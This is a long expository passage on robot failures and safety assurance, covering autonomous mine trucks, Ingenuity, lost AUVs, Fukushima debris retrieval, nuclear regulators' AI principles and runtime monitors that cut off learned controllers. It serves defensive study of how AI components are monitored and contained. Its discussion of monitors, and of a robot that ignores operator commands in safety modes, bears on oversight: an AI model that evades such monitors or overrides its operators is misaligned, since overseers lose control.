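The collision mentioned earlier between an autonomous truck and a water cart originated in the planning of the road. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. It was night, and the water cart was coming the other way. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked it on the ground.

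The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver tried to swerve and had minor injuries.

The collision was mainly the fault of the mine's procedure, which let staff release a road in the software before anyone had marked it in the pit. The regulator called the process for managing such changes inadequate. A driver who knew the truck's path would have kept clear, but the only way for this driver to learn of the turn was from a screen, while driving at night on a road with no sign of an intersection. A simple rule would be to keep a new road locked in the system until someone in the pit confirms that the signs are up.

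### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity crashed on its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024. It was meant to rise 12 metres, take pictures and land. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), about 20 seconds after take-off the navigation system could no longer find enough features on the sand to track, so it couldn't estimate the helicopter's sideways speed. At 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

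Pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades. The team first thought the blades had hit the ground, but all four had broken about a third of the way from the tip, which suggested they had experienced similar loads. The investigators now think the most likely of several possible explanations is that the helicopter landed while moving sideways on a steep slope and tipped so abruptly that the blades snapped.

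SpaceNews reports that Ingenuity's navigation system was already having trouble on Flight 70, two flights before the crash, and that the same problem forced an emergency landing on Flight 71. The helicopter landed moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for. It appeared undamaged, and the team planned Flight 72 as a short hop to determine its position. The investigators can't rule out that hidden damage from Flight 71 contributed to the crash.

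Ingenuity's engineers knew how its camera worked and had seen it fail, so the crash is hard to blame on a lack of understanding. They had designed the navigation for flat, pebbly ground and up to five flights. A rover that can't track its movement on bland terrain can stop until engineers help, as Perseverance did in late 2024, but a helicopter has to land even without a reliable speed estimate. The decision to fly again is more open to question, though the team couldn't inspect Ingenuity by hand, and leaving it on the ground would also have ended its mission.

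### Vehicles lost under ice

After a subsea failure, investigators may have no vehicle to examine. In early 2024, Ran, a seven-metre AUV, failed to return from the last planned dive of an Antarctic expedition. The crew had no continuous contact with it under the ice, which was 200 to 500 metres thick. They searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a partner in the research, says the vehicle is under the Dotson Ice Shelf.

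In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, the expedition's leader, Anna Wåhlin, said, "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice." The crew had built up to the difficult dives in stages and knew they might lose the vehicle. Without its log, nobody can say whether they could have prevented the loss.

An earlier loss was that of Autosub2, a British AUV that disappeared beneath 250 metres of ice in February 2005. A beacon gave its position, but the crew couldn't reach it, so the board of inquiry estimated the likelihood of each possible failure (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). The board judged a command to abort the mission and a loss of power equally likely, then estimated where the original fault had come from.

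| Origin of the fault | Estimated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

By this estimate, Autosub2 would probably have been lost even if its operators had understood it better. The percentages are judgements about one vehicle, so they don't show that operators cause 7% of AUV losses. From them, the engineers knew to look first at the electrical connectors and wiring. The board also criticised the design team for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk.

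Investigators can be far more definite about the cause of a failure when they recover the vehicle. Autosub 3, the successor, went missing in the Celtic Sea, and a ship retrieved it from the seabed a few weeks later. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* traces the accident to a faulty navigation sensor, which sent the vehicle in the wrong direction until it hit the seabed and became entangled in a fishing net.

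### Two interruptions at Fukushima

The nuclear case involves a remotely operated machine that made no decisions of its own. In August 2024, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began trying to use a telescopic device to take a small sample of melted fuel from a damaged reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. Workers extend the device by connecting five push pipes behind it in a fixed order. On 22 August, a final check revealed that the first pipe was in fourth place, and TEPCO stopped the work.

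TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) traces the mistake to 27 July. Contract workers had carried four of the five pipes into place when their radiation exposure neared the day's planned dose. They were in a hurry to leave and reported that all five were there. Because of the radiation, their manager accepted this without going to look.

The next day, the workers threaded a cable through the four pipes. The manager noticed that one was missing, found it, and assumed it was pipe 2 without reading its number. Pipes 2, 3 and 4 have the same design, so putting it fourth seemed harmless and would spare the workers some exposure. It was actually pipe 1, which looks the same from outside but lacks the screw holes. TEPCO's staff checked that the cable was in but didn't check the order of the pipes.

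The operators in the remote control room couldn't read the numbers on their screens, so knowing the device better wouldn't have helped them. TEPCO blames a lack of checks and training in which the pipes had always been laid out correctly. But the workers and their manager had both skipped a check to limit their exposure to radiation, and they would still have had that reason to skip it if they had been told to check more carefully. TEPCO also decided to add more identification markings to the pipes, which should make the check quicker.

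Work resumed on 10 September. A week later, two of the device's four cameras stopped sending pictures to the control room. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) gives high radiation as a probable cause. TEPCO's restart plan had included checking the cameras, but passing a check outside the reactor doesn't guarantee that a camera will keep working inside it.

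Engineers tried switching the cameras on and off where the radiation was lower, then applying a higher voltage, but neither worked. Before replacing the cameras, staff practised on a mock-up to find out whether they could do the job in cotton gloves and three layers of rubber gloves. The trial resumed on 28 October. According to Japan's industry ministry (METI, 2025), the device retrieved two samples of less than a gram each, the first on 7 November and the second the following April.

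### What has to change before the robot works again

If investigators know the cause of a failure, fixing it is the obvious condition for resuming, but the repair may only cover failures as bad as the last one. After Ingenuity's sixth flight, engineers changed its software to cope with lost images. NASA JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* reports that the fix worked for the next 46 flights, until Flight 53 lost more images than it allowed for. The team had kept a safe state that didn't depend on the repair. A separate program called LAND_NOW, which responds to a few dozen kinds of trouble, landed the helicopter early.

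When the cause of a loss is unknown, the owner can still protect the next vehicle against the most likely causes. Ran's replacement, due in the winter of 2026/27, will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. These precautions are sensible, but nobody knows whether they would have prevented Ran's loss.

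Operators may also have to accept tighter limits. After an autonomous drill rig hit a parked vehicle, the mine stopped the rest of its autonomous fleet while it tested the hazard detection. This was prudent because machines with the same software may share the fault. Limits for bad weather are harder to set. Two autonomous trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar in 2019. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* noted that the state's code of practice had only a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather, so a mine had to decide how wet a ramp could be before work stopped.

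Griffiths and Trembanis report that the inquiry recommended a risk management strategy suited to AUVs. The Autosub team then asked experts to estimate the probability of losing Autosub3 in coastal water, in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf (Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis, 2008, *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*). The experts based their estimates on the vehicle's past faults.

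An owner can use such an estimate to decide how many missions to allow. If each mission has the same probability of loss, p, the probability of losing the vehicle at some point in n missions is:

L = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1% risk per mission adds up to about 10% over ten missions, and a 5% risk to about 40%. A crew might accept either risk for a single dive, so someone responsible for the whole campaign should agree to the total.

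An engineer and the operators should have to agree too. The engineer should confirm that the repair deals with the cause, and the operators should confirm that they can recognise the fault if it returns. At Fukushima, TEPCO took over checks it had left to its contractor and brought in people with experience of difficult field work to review every step. In Western Australia, a mines inspector can also prohibit work, even if the company has decided to resume.

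Restarting is itself dangerous. The two trucks that moved during boarding and the truck that reversed into a parked one were all resuming work after a network fault. Australia's Mining Monthly describes a similar case in Queensland, where an autonomous truck reversed into an excavator after communication returned. The state's inspectorate told mines to review how they start up after an outage. An operator should have to confirm that the area is clear before any machine moves, even if the fault lasted only a minute.

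After a failure, operators may trust a robot too little or too much, and either may need correcting. Failures tend to affect trust more than successes do, so some operators will avoid a robot even after engineers have properly repaired it. Others become careless. DMIRS suspected that earlier communication problems had made the workers at the boarding incident less alert to danger.

Explaining the cause helps with both problems, because an operator who knows why the robot failed can tell which situations are still risky. The operator should then watch the robot repeat the failed task, first in a simulator and then somewhere a second failure would do little harm. Ran's successor could have such a trial close to home, since the university also plans to use it in waters such as the Baltic Sea, where a vehicle in trouble can usually surface.

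## What regulators and certifiers ask for before a robot may work

A robot's owner often needs approval from others before the robot may work. An independent body may have to certify that the machine meets a standard, and a regulator may have to permit its use at a particular site. The organisation running a mission may also hold its own acceptance review. People loosely call a robot "certified" after any of these, although they are different decisions.

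A certificate shows that a product meets a published standard. A haul truck, for example, may have passed a test of how well its electronics resist radio interference. That result still holds when the truck moves to another mine, but the test doesn't cover how the truck will behave on a wet ramp.

A regulator usually approves a robot for one use in one place. A robot approved to inspect one nuclear store could need a new assessment for the building next door, where a collision might do more damage. In an acceptance review, the robot's owners judge whether it is ready. They know the robot best, but they also want the mission to go ahead.

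*Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* (Luckcuck, 2019) reports on a workshop about the difficulty of getting permission to use autonomous robots on British nuclear sites. A certificate alone would not resolve that difficulty. An operator who hears that a robot is certified should ask who certified it, against which standard, and whether the certificate covers the software it is now running.

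### Safety cases at British nuclear sites

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the company that holds the site licence. The company writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use and place. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can examine the case and may have to give permission before the work starts.

The company has to show that the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means taking every precaution whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the company may count risks over the plant's whole lifetime. This can favour a robot, because the comparison includes the radiation workers would otherwise receive. The company keeps its legal responsibility even if it buys the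 robot's AI from a supplier.

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot containing AI, to show what is already possible and what would need better tools. ONR has since worked through real proposals from four companies, involving three tasks. It did this in a "regulatory sandbox", which ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and let regulators and companies discuss a planned use before anyone asked for permission.

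| Task | What the AI would do | Accuracy | What limits the harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting welds | Sort radiographs into cleared and defective | Target: detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews all serious defects and a sample of the rest |
| Filling waste containers | Judge from video how runny radioactive sludge is | Target: at least two right out of every three drops | Qualified staff decide how much to put in |
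| Sorting waste | Pick out certain items by sight | About 80% at present | A gamma detector checks the items it picks out |

An AI that sorts waste with 80% accuracy could be acceptable, even though the present manual sorting puts no waste in the wrong category. That depends on what happens to the items the AI overlooks, which the gamma detector doesn't check. Leaving them with the more radioactive waste costs money, but if they stay with the less radioactive waste, some may end up in a store that isn't built for them.

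The participants drafted a mock safety case with three main claims: the requirements are clear enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will go on meeting them. The third claim needs special care with learned software, because its behaviour can change when the incoming data changes, even if nobody has changed the program. ONR doesn't expect a company to repeat every test after every change, but the company should have a way to decide which changes matter.

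ONR found no fundamental reason why the sandbox proposals would be incompatible with existing rules, but this is not a formal regulatory position. The sandbox covered only narrow AI that learns from labelled examples, stays fixed after training and doesn't control a robot's movements. ONR's conclusion doesn't cover a harder case that the University of York has studied, a robot arm that learns by trial and error to do decommissioning tasks in a glovebox.

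ONR thinks operators would benefit from knowing roughly how the AI works, what it is for and how it fails. This resembles the engineering understanding that the Bristol operators wanted. ONR also wants companies to consider whether staff will lose the skills they would need if the AI stopped working.

### Principles from three nuclear regulators

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out shared principles for AI. The paper is neither a set of requirements nor official guidance. If one of the three accepts a use of AI, the others can still reject a similar one.

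The regulators classify an AI system by how serious its failure would be and how much it does without a person. Systems that rate high on both are the hardest to justify. With these systems, someone may be able to check the AI's output, but not before it takes effect, so either the AI has to work properly or sturdier parts of the system have to limit the damage.

In 2024 the regulators knew of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they didn't think testing alone could provide enough assurance. They suggest surrounding the AI with simpler equipment that restricts what it can do. For a robot arm, this could be a conventional controller that limits the arm's speed and reach whatever the AI commands. They also say AI may be the wrong choice if something simpler would do the job.

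By April 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation was seeing signs that this kind of design could make it possible to show that some AI systems are safe. Research it had commissioned still found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but did find that AI could work safely alongside other technology in a wide range of nuclear applications.

One example from the three regulators is a robot that takes over hazardous work in a glovebox. They suggest that the risk of the robot damaging the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. That depends on the robot, as participants in Luckcuck's workshop noted that a powerful arm could break through a glovebox more easily than a person could, because the designers planned only for human strength. A company would have to limit the arm's force or strengthen the box before using the regulators'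 argument.

The regulators are also concerned about how people will supervise AI. Reactor operators can memorise a control circuit and notice when it behaves oddly, but they can't do this with a learned system whose reasoning is hidden. Some may distrust every decision it makes, and others may stop checking because it is usually right. The regulators want designers to work out how operators will know they need to intervene, how control will pass to a person, and when it may return to the AI.

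### Why an operator may not count as a safeguard

ONR commissioned the *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Adelard proposes judging an AI component partly by whether anyone would notice it failing. The table gives Adelard's rating of the risk of using such a component.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
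|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure is hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard concludes that a safety case can't assume an operator will step in, because some AI errors look just like correct answers. If a robot inspecting a wall reports a crack as a shadow, nobody may have a reason to look again. A company that names the operator as a safeguard should therefore show that operators catch such errors, for example by planting some in a simulator.

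Adelard recommends starting with AI that gives advice or has limited control before moving to full autonomy. It thinks the British nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases, finding the gaps. In the second phase, within one to five years, the first AI components would enter systems with modest safety demands. In the third, within three to ten years, AI would enter control rooms. These timings are rough, and Adelard expects the pace to depend on how much the industry wants the technology.

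*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that takes some decisions away from the operator. Its example robot patrols four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for recovery when it passes a higher one. In both modes the robot ignores the operator's commands, so nobody can override the safety response.

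This would prevent a hurried operator from driving the robot deeper into danger. But the robot would stop where the radiation is high and the operator couldn't drive it out, so a person might have to go in and fetch it. The design would also be hard to reconcile with rules that give the operator complete control throughout a job. The safety case would have to show that stopping in high radiation is safer than leaving by a route already known to be clear.

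### Four machines from nuclear companies

Six people from ONR attended Luckcuck's workshop in April 2019. Four nuclear organisations presented machines they were using or developing, and discussion groups considered what would change if the machines became more autonomous.

| Organisation | Machine | What the software did | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Atomic Energy Authority | Two arms for maintaining a fusion reactor, which copied an operator's movements | Could return the arms to a home position | Nobody entered while residual radiation was high |
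| National Nuclear Laboratory | Laser cutter on a robot arm | Planned the cut between two points the operator chose | The laser worked only when it pointed at a reinforced plate |
| Sellafield Ltd | Laser cutter for contaminated waste | Followed a cutting plan based on a scan | A "fuse curtain" cut the power if the laser strayed |
| Atomic Weapons Establishment | Robot arm in a glovebox | Made no decisions | Controls on access, and a system to stop the arm breaching the box |

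Most of the protection was physical. Luckcuck found that most nuclear operators, by default, made no safety claims for their software and assumed it would fail. This is a sound way to introduce a learned controller for a fixed machine. If a laser loses power whenever it is aimed outside the safe area, the company using it doesn't have to prove that the software will never aim it there.

Physical barriers work less well for a robot that has to move around, because a company can't put a reinforced plate behind everything an inspection robot might hit. Sealing a machine in also makes it harder to repair, and when it breaks down, people may have to enter the place the machine was meant to keep them out of. As robots take on more varied work, some safety claims will have to rest on software, so companies will need better evidence about that software.

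Participants also thought full autonomy could simplify the safety case, because a robot would do a task the same way every time and never get tired. The company would still need a fallback, such as remote control or a way to pull the robot out. The *RAIN Principles for Safe Autonomous Systems White Paper*, which came from a research programme on nuclear robots, offers further principles to be used with existing standards. The people most at risk from the systems it covers are the workers who use or operate them.

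### Mines in Western Australia

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum. A court can use it to judge what precautions were reasonable, and an inspector can refer to it when ordering improvements or stopping work. A mine may use another method if it is at least as safe.

WorkSafe Western Australia still publishes the code, on a page it last updated in February 2025. The code refers to a 1994 law and to a project management plan that needs approval, but the state has since changed its legislation. Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022) reports that a mine operator must now have a safety management system before mining starts. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin considers this system only vaguely comparable to the old plan. A mine can still use the code's technical advice, but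 should follow the newer regulations for legal procedure.

Under the code, an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as an ordinary one, even when it loses communications. If part of the system fails, the machine should shut down into a safe condition. The supplier should provide test procedures and evidence about components, and explain the remaining risks. The mine should test the system on site, train its staff, and keep records of every change to the control system.

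The code's chapters on design and testing don't mention learned software, but their provisions on changes would still be useful for it. Under them, a mine should approve a change beforehand and test the system again afterwards, so a retrained obstacle detector would need both steps. The mine can do this only if the manufacturer reports the change, and mines often get little information of that kind. Most of these provisions are advice, which the code marks with "should", rather than legal duties, which it marks with "must".

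Under the code, workers are expected to recognise when a machine isn't behaving as intended and to know how conditions affect it. The code also covers how people respond to warnings. But it doesn't apply to remote operations centres, where many controllers now work. General safety duties still apply in those centres, but the code gives no specific advice on workload or shift changes for them.

The international standard for these machines, ISO 17757, was published in 2017 and revised in 2019. It covers the machines and the systems they depend on, including networks and software, in surface and underground mines. The Western Australian working group met the ISO committee in 2014 to keep the two documents consistent. A manufacturer can use the standard to show that it has considered the known hazards, but meeting the standard doesn't give a mine permission to operate.

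Permission doesn't automatically carry over from one Australian state to another either. Burns (2022), in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation*, explains that the states regulate workplace safety and the federal government has no power over them in this area. A company that moves its trucks from Western Australia to New South Wales can reuse its test results, but should expect different regulators to look at the new mine.

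### Underwater vehicles and classification

The owner, its insurer, the client and maritime authorities may all have a say in whether an AUV is allowed to dive, as no single regulator decides. Larger vessels usually also need approval from a classification society, an organisation that checks ships against its own technical rules. Insurers and national authorities rely on these checks, which gives the rules a good deal of practical force.

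DNV, a classification society based in Norway, published a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018 and added formal classes for them in 2025. Under the guideline, the owner describes how the vessel will work, including which tasks people will do and which software will do. The owner also defines a "minimum risk condition", much like a safe state, for the vessel to enter when it can't continue. In 2023 DNV added a recommended practice for assuring systems that contain AI.

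This guidance fits an uncrewed surface boat better than a small research AUV, which may have no class certificate. The AUV's owner then has to decide what risk is acceptable, as the Autosub team did when it asked experts to estimate the probability of losing the vehicle. The human role is also less clearly defined than on an ordinary ship because Britain is still developing national standards for remote operators.

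### Space agencies approve their own missions

NASA can let a rover steer itself without a licence from an outside safety regulator. A board that includes people from outside the project reviews it at several stages, from early design to readiness for operations. These reviews usually cover one machine on one mission, so the board can seldom decide by applying an existing standard.

The evidence comes largely from tests and rehearsals. Before Perseverance's onboard planner took over, the team ran trials on Mars and agreed on when to go back to the old method. For the two drives that an AI model planned, engineers tested the commands on a virtual rover and drivers reviewed the routes. In both cases, people had to find any serious mistake before sending the plan, because nobody could step in during the drive.

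The body that writes common standards for the European Space Agency and its suppliers published a handbook on machine learning in 2024. The handbook gives advice, unlike the body's standards, which contain requirements that an agency can put into a contract. A project that uses learned software therefore still has to agree with its reviewers on what evidence will be enough.

### Regulators compare inspection robots

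Robots that inspect pipelines may use similar navigation software to those that inspect nuclear stores, but different authorities oversee them. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester in September 2024 where six regulatory and assurance bodies discussed such robots. After talks from each body, groups worked through examples from underwater, nuclear, rail and drone inspection.

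Participants discussed what makes autonomous inspection robots hard to assure, what evidence would help, and how their safety cases should differ from those of other machines. They wanted to consider assurance from the start of a robot's design, which could save developers a lot of work. For example, a log of the robot's decisions is much easier to add while engineers are still writing the software than when the robot is ready to ship and a regulator has asked for the log.

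A shared approach could also let developers reuse some evidence. Tests of how well a robot recognises rust might be useful both in a tunnel and under an oil platform, if the lighting and surfaces are similar. The consequences of missing the rust would differ, so each site would still need its own safety case. ONR's sandbox led to a similar conclusion about moving AI between nuclear applications: the lessons can carry over, but the company has to assess the system again.

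### The dispute over pace

A strong argument for faster approval is that workers keep doing the dangerous job by hand while a company gathers more evidence about a robot. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that autonomous waste sorting could take people out of harm's way and save more than £400 million. The authority would benefit from those savings itself, but delay would still leave its workers exposed to danger.

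The government has taken up part of this argument. In November 2025 its Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made 47 recommendations, including one for a programme to increase the use of AI and other digital technology in the nuclear sector. The government accepted all 47 in March 2026.

The rules themselves are less clearly the cause of the delay. Luckcuck found in 2019 that people believed nuclear operators didn't want autonomy and ONR wouldn't readily permit it. These beliefs seem to have delayed even partly autonomous systems, although six ONR staff had come to the workshop to discuss how such systems might be approved. ONR has an interest in defending its framework, but its sandbox supports the view that clearer expectations would help more than new laws.

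Some people worry that safety cases will get less scrutiny when everyone is in a hurry. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that a safety case exists to show that the people responsible understand the risks. AI can now write much of the paperwork, and the result may look coherent even if nobody has understood it. The company and the regulator could then both approve a robot based on a document that neither could explain.

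This is a serious danger because nothing looks wrong until the robot fails. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes that each person involved in a decision write down what they understand, so that others can challenge it. The proposal is at an early stage, and some of the evidence for the problem comes from programmers using AI rather than from safety engineers. Asking a manager to explain a robot's worst failure without notes would be a simple way to start.

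Whether waiting is safer depends on how likely the robot is to do worse than people, and how much worse. Suppose the manual work causes 10 units of harm a year. A good robot would reduce this to 2, and a bad one would raise it to 50. If p is the probability that the robot is bad, waiting for a year causes less expected harm during that year when:

p × (50 − 10) > (1 − p) × (10 − 2)

This is true if p is more than one in six. Now suppose the robot works in a sealed cell with physical limits on its movement, so a bad robot would cause only 14 units of harm. Waiting is then better only if p is more than two in three. Nobody can yet calculate p reliably for learned software, but a company can often reduce the harm a bad robot could do.

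That is a good reason to approve contained robots sooner than those that roam freely. ONR similarly suggests starting early use with strict controls and relaxing them as experience shows which are unnecessary. Bloomfield's concern applies here too, because a year without accidents may show only that the controls worked. Before removing a control, the company should be able to explain what the robot would have done without it.

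## Building the evidence that a learned controller is safe

An engineer can usually work out what a conventional controller would have done by reading its rule. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram research satellite from two German universities, carries a conventional controller and a learned one for the same job, turning to face a chosen direction. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe both. Slightly simplified, the conventional controller follows one rule:

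τ = −k₁e − k₂ω

Here τ is the turning force, e the pointing error and ω the satellite's rotation rate. An inspector can see that a larger error produces a larger turning force and that the second term slows the rotation. Engineers chose k₁ and k₂ by hand.

The learned controller takes in 39 numbers describing the satellite's present and previous state and passes them through three layers of 64 artificial neurons. Layers of that size give it about 11,000 adjustable numbers, and an inspector can't work out from them what rule the controller follows.

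Approval is also difficult because neural networks tend to do well between their training examples and badly beyond them. A third problem is that a retrained network needs a new argument that it is safe. Operators tightened InnoCube's safety limits shortly before the first test, so the engineers later trained the controller for another billion simulated steps, with a penalty for turning too fast. They could have calculated the effect of changing k₂ in the conventional rule, but they can't calculate the effect of retraining a network.

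### Demonstrations, but no approvals yet

There is no public record of a regulator approving a learned controller to move a robot in routine work in any of the four settings, though Spot's legs and some haul trucks may already use one. The best-documented uses are three demonstrations in orbit in 2025, all of which had conventional software as a safeguard.

Two of them used Astrobee, a cube about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to fly inside the International Space Station. On 27 May, engineers from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its normal controller with a learned one for about seven minutes. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres, including leaving the dock, turning 20 degrees each way and moving half a metre.

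The robot's first attempt to redock failed. When the position error passed a preset threshold, the software switched to the normal controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. The team couldn't determine the cause of the failure from the data but suspects that the robot had misjudged its position.

The learned controller was less accurate than the normal one in simulation, on the ground and in flight, but it was good enough to complete the simple movements. Chapin and colleagues are interested in it because they expect to train new behaviours in minutes or hours, whereas a skilled operator of one satellite-repair robot needs hours to days to prepare and check a single operation. They leave verifiable safety guarantees to future research.

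InnoCube's learned controller first ran on 30 October and brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds. On 17 December, the retrained version made seven turns in one session and settled in 44 to 96 seconds each time. The accuracy figures come from the same gyroscopes that guided the controller, so gyroscope drift would have caused pointing errors that the figures didn't show. The team ran the conventional controller through the same seven turns for reference, but the comparison wasn't fair because nobody had tuned that controller for high accuracy.

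Nuclear work is also at the demonstration stage. The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes a January 2025 event where researchers showed regulators and companies how they were assuring the safety of a robotic arm. The event let them discuss the evidence, but it did not authorise anyone to use the arm on radioactive material.

### Stating the operating envelope

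Developers should state the operating envelope first, because it determines which tests are relevant. InnoCube's training settings contain much of this information. The simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15%, its starting rotation by up to 5 degrees per second on each axis, and the error in compensating for its own magnetism by up to 25%.

The real satellite soon behaved in ways the simulator hadn't. The wheels that turn it took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and sometimes did not respond to commands near standstill. One wheel's speed reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute without any effect on the satellite's direction. The controller coped, but on 8 December an unresponsive wheel delayed the controller, which took 132 seconds to settle.

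On 13 December, the satellite began a turn while already rotating at 6.2 degrees per second, faster than at the start of any training turn. It settled in 58 seconds. Training turns had probably reached similar speeds partway through, so this was a mild departure from training conditions, and a single success isn't enough reason to widen the operating envelope.

An AUV team also has to decide how the vehicle will detect that it has left the envelope, because the crew may not be in contact with it. The vehicle can often estimate the strength of a current, but detecting that the seabed looks unlike anything in the software's training images is much harder.

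### Giving the learned part a limited job

A mistake by a learned component does less harm if other software must check its output before the robot moves. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone tested this arrangement on Astrobee on 13 February 2025 (*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, 2025).

The team's neural network suggested a route, and a conventional program then improved it step by step until the route met limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. Without the network, the program started from a straight line. The robot flew 18 trajectories around virtual obstacles or through open space, and the team compared how long the program took to find a route with and without the network's suggestion.

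| Type of movement | Starting from a straight line | Starting from the network's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Movement with rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

The last row is the most useful for a safety argument. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network usually generated a route that broke the limits, for example by going straight through the obstacle. The conventional program had to repair the route, which took about 1.5 seconds longer than starting from a straight line. If the network had steered the robot directly, the same mistake could have caused a collision.

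This protection depends on the conventional program having the correct positions of the robot and the obstacles. Astrobee finds its position by matching camera images to a map, and it drifted in parts of the station with few visual features. Banerjee and colleagues therefore chose areas with more features and kept an operator ready to take over.

The learned part of an underwater vehicle's controller can be limited to recognising things. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small vehicle that follows pipes or cables and uses neural networks to interpret its sonar images. Researchers verified properties of these networks and parts of the complete control system. They also developed a way to calculate during the mission which positions the vehicle could reach next, allowing for uncertainty about the water. A runtime monitor could use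 such a calculation to stop the vehicle before a collision becomes possible.

Limiting a network's job also limits its benefit. The network on Astrobee saved a few seconds of computing and gave the robot no new abilities. That is a sensible first use, but companies that want a robot to handle objects no engineer has described will need to rely more on learning.

### Adding an independent runtime monitor

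When a learned controller moves the robot directly, a monitor can cut it off. The InnoCube satellite has a monitor called the Safety Cage. The engineers first listed ways the satellite could fail and how serious each failure would be. Rotation faster than 20 degrees per second could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and make it harder to track the Sun.

They therefore limited the speed and turning force of the wheels and added a module that switches the controller off if a sensor reading passes a limit. The satellite then drifts without commands, which is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. An operator has to reset the system afterwards. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

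The wheel limit works even if nobody knows why the controller has failed. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way, and if both start at rest:

ω = (J₁ / J₂) × Ω

Here Ω is the wheel's speed, J₁ its resistance to turning and J₂ the satellite's. At the later speed limits, this gives the satellite a maximum rotation rate of about 12 degrees per second around two axes and 24 around the third. The wheel limit alone can't guarantee that rotation around the third axis stays below 20 degrees per second, so the satellite also needs the direct check on its rotation rate.

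Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor of this kind for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. ROS is widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot. In their design, one system navigates and a separate safety program can override it. They tested it on a small four-wheeled vehicle with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

The safety program enforces a single rule: the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The program does this in four steps.

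1. The program reads the lidar scan and finds the shortest distance.
2. If that distance is below 5 centimetres, it records the belief "too close".
3. The belief triggers its only plan, which is to send a stop signal.
4. A program between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every speed command with zero.

In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the navigation settings, and it still stopped the robot several times afterward. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit, but they don't report how many trials they ran. The navigation software was conventional, so the tests show that the override works but not how well it would contain a learned controller.

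The monitor also wasn't fully independent. It used the same lidar and computer as the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues would prefer separate computers and duplicate sensors. Another weakness is that the robot moves again as soon as the stop signals end, much like the haul trucks that restarted by themselves.

### Proving properties of the rule-based parts

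A safety program with one plan is small enough for mathematical proof. Benjumea and colleagues used model checking, in which software explores every possible course of a program, to prove this statement:

G (too close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually". Whenever the program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe the robot has stopped.

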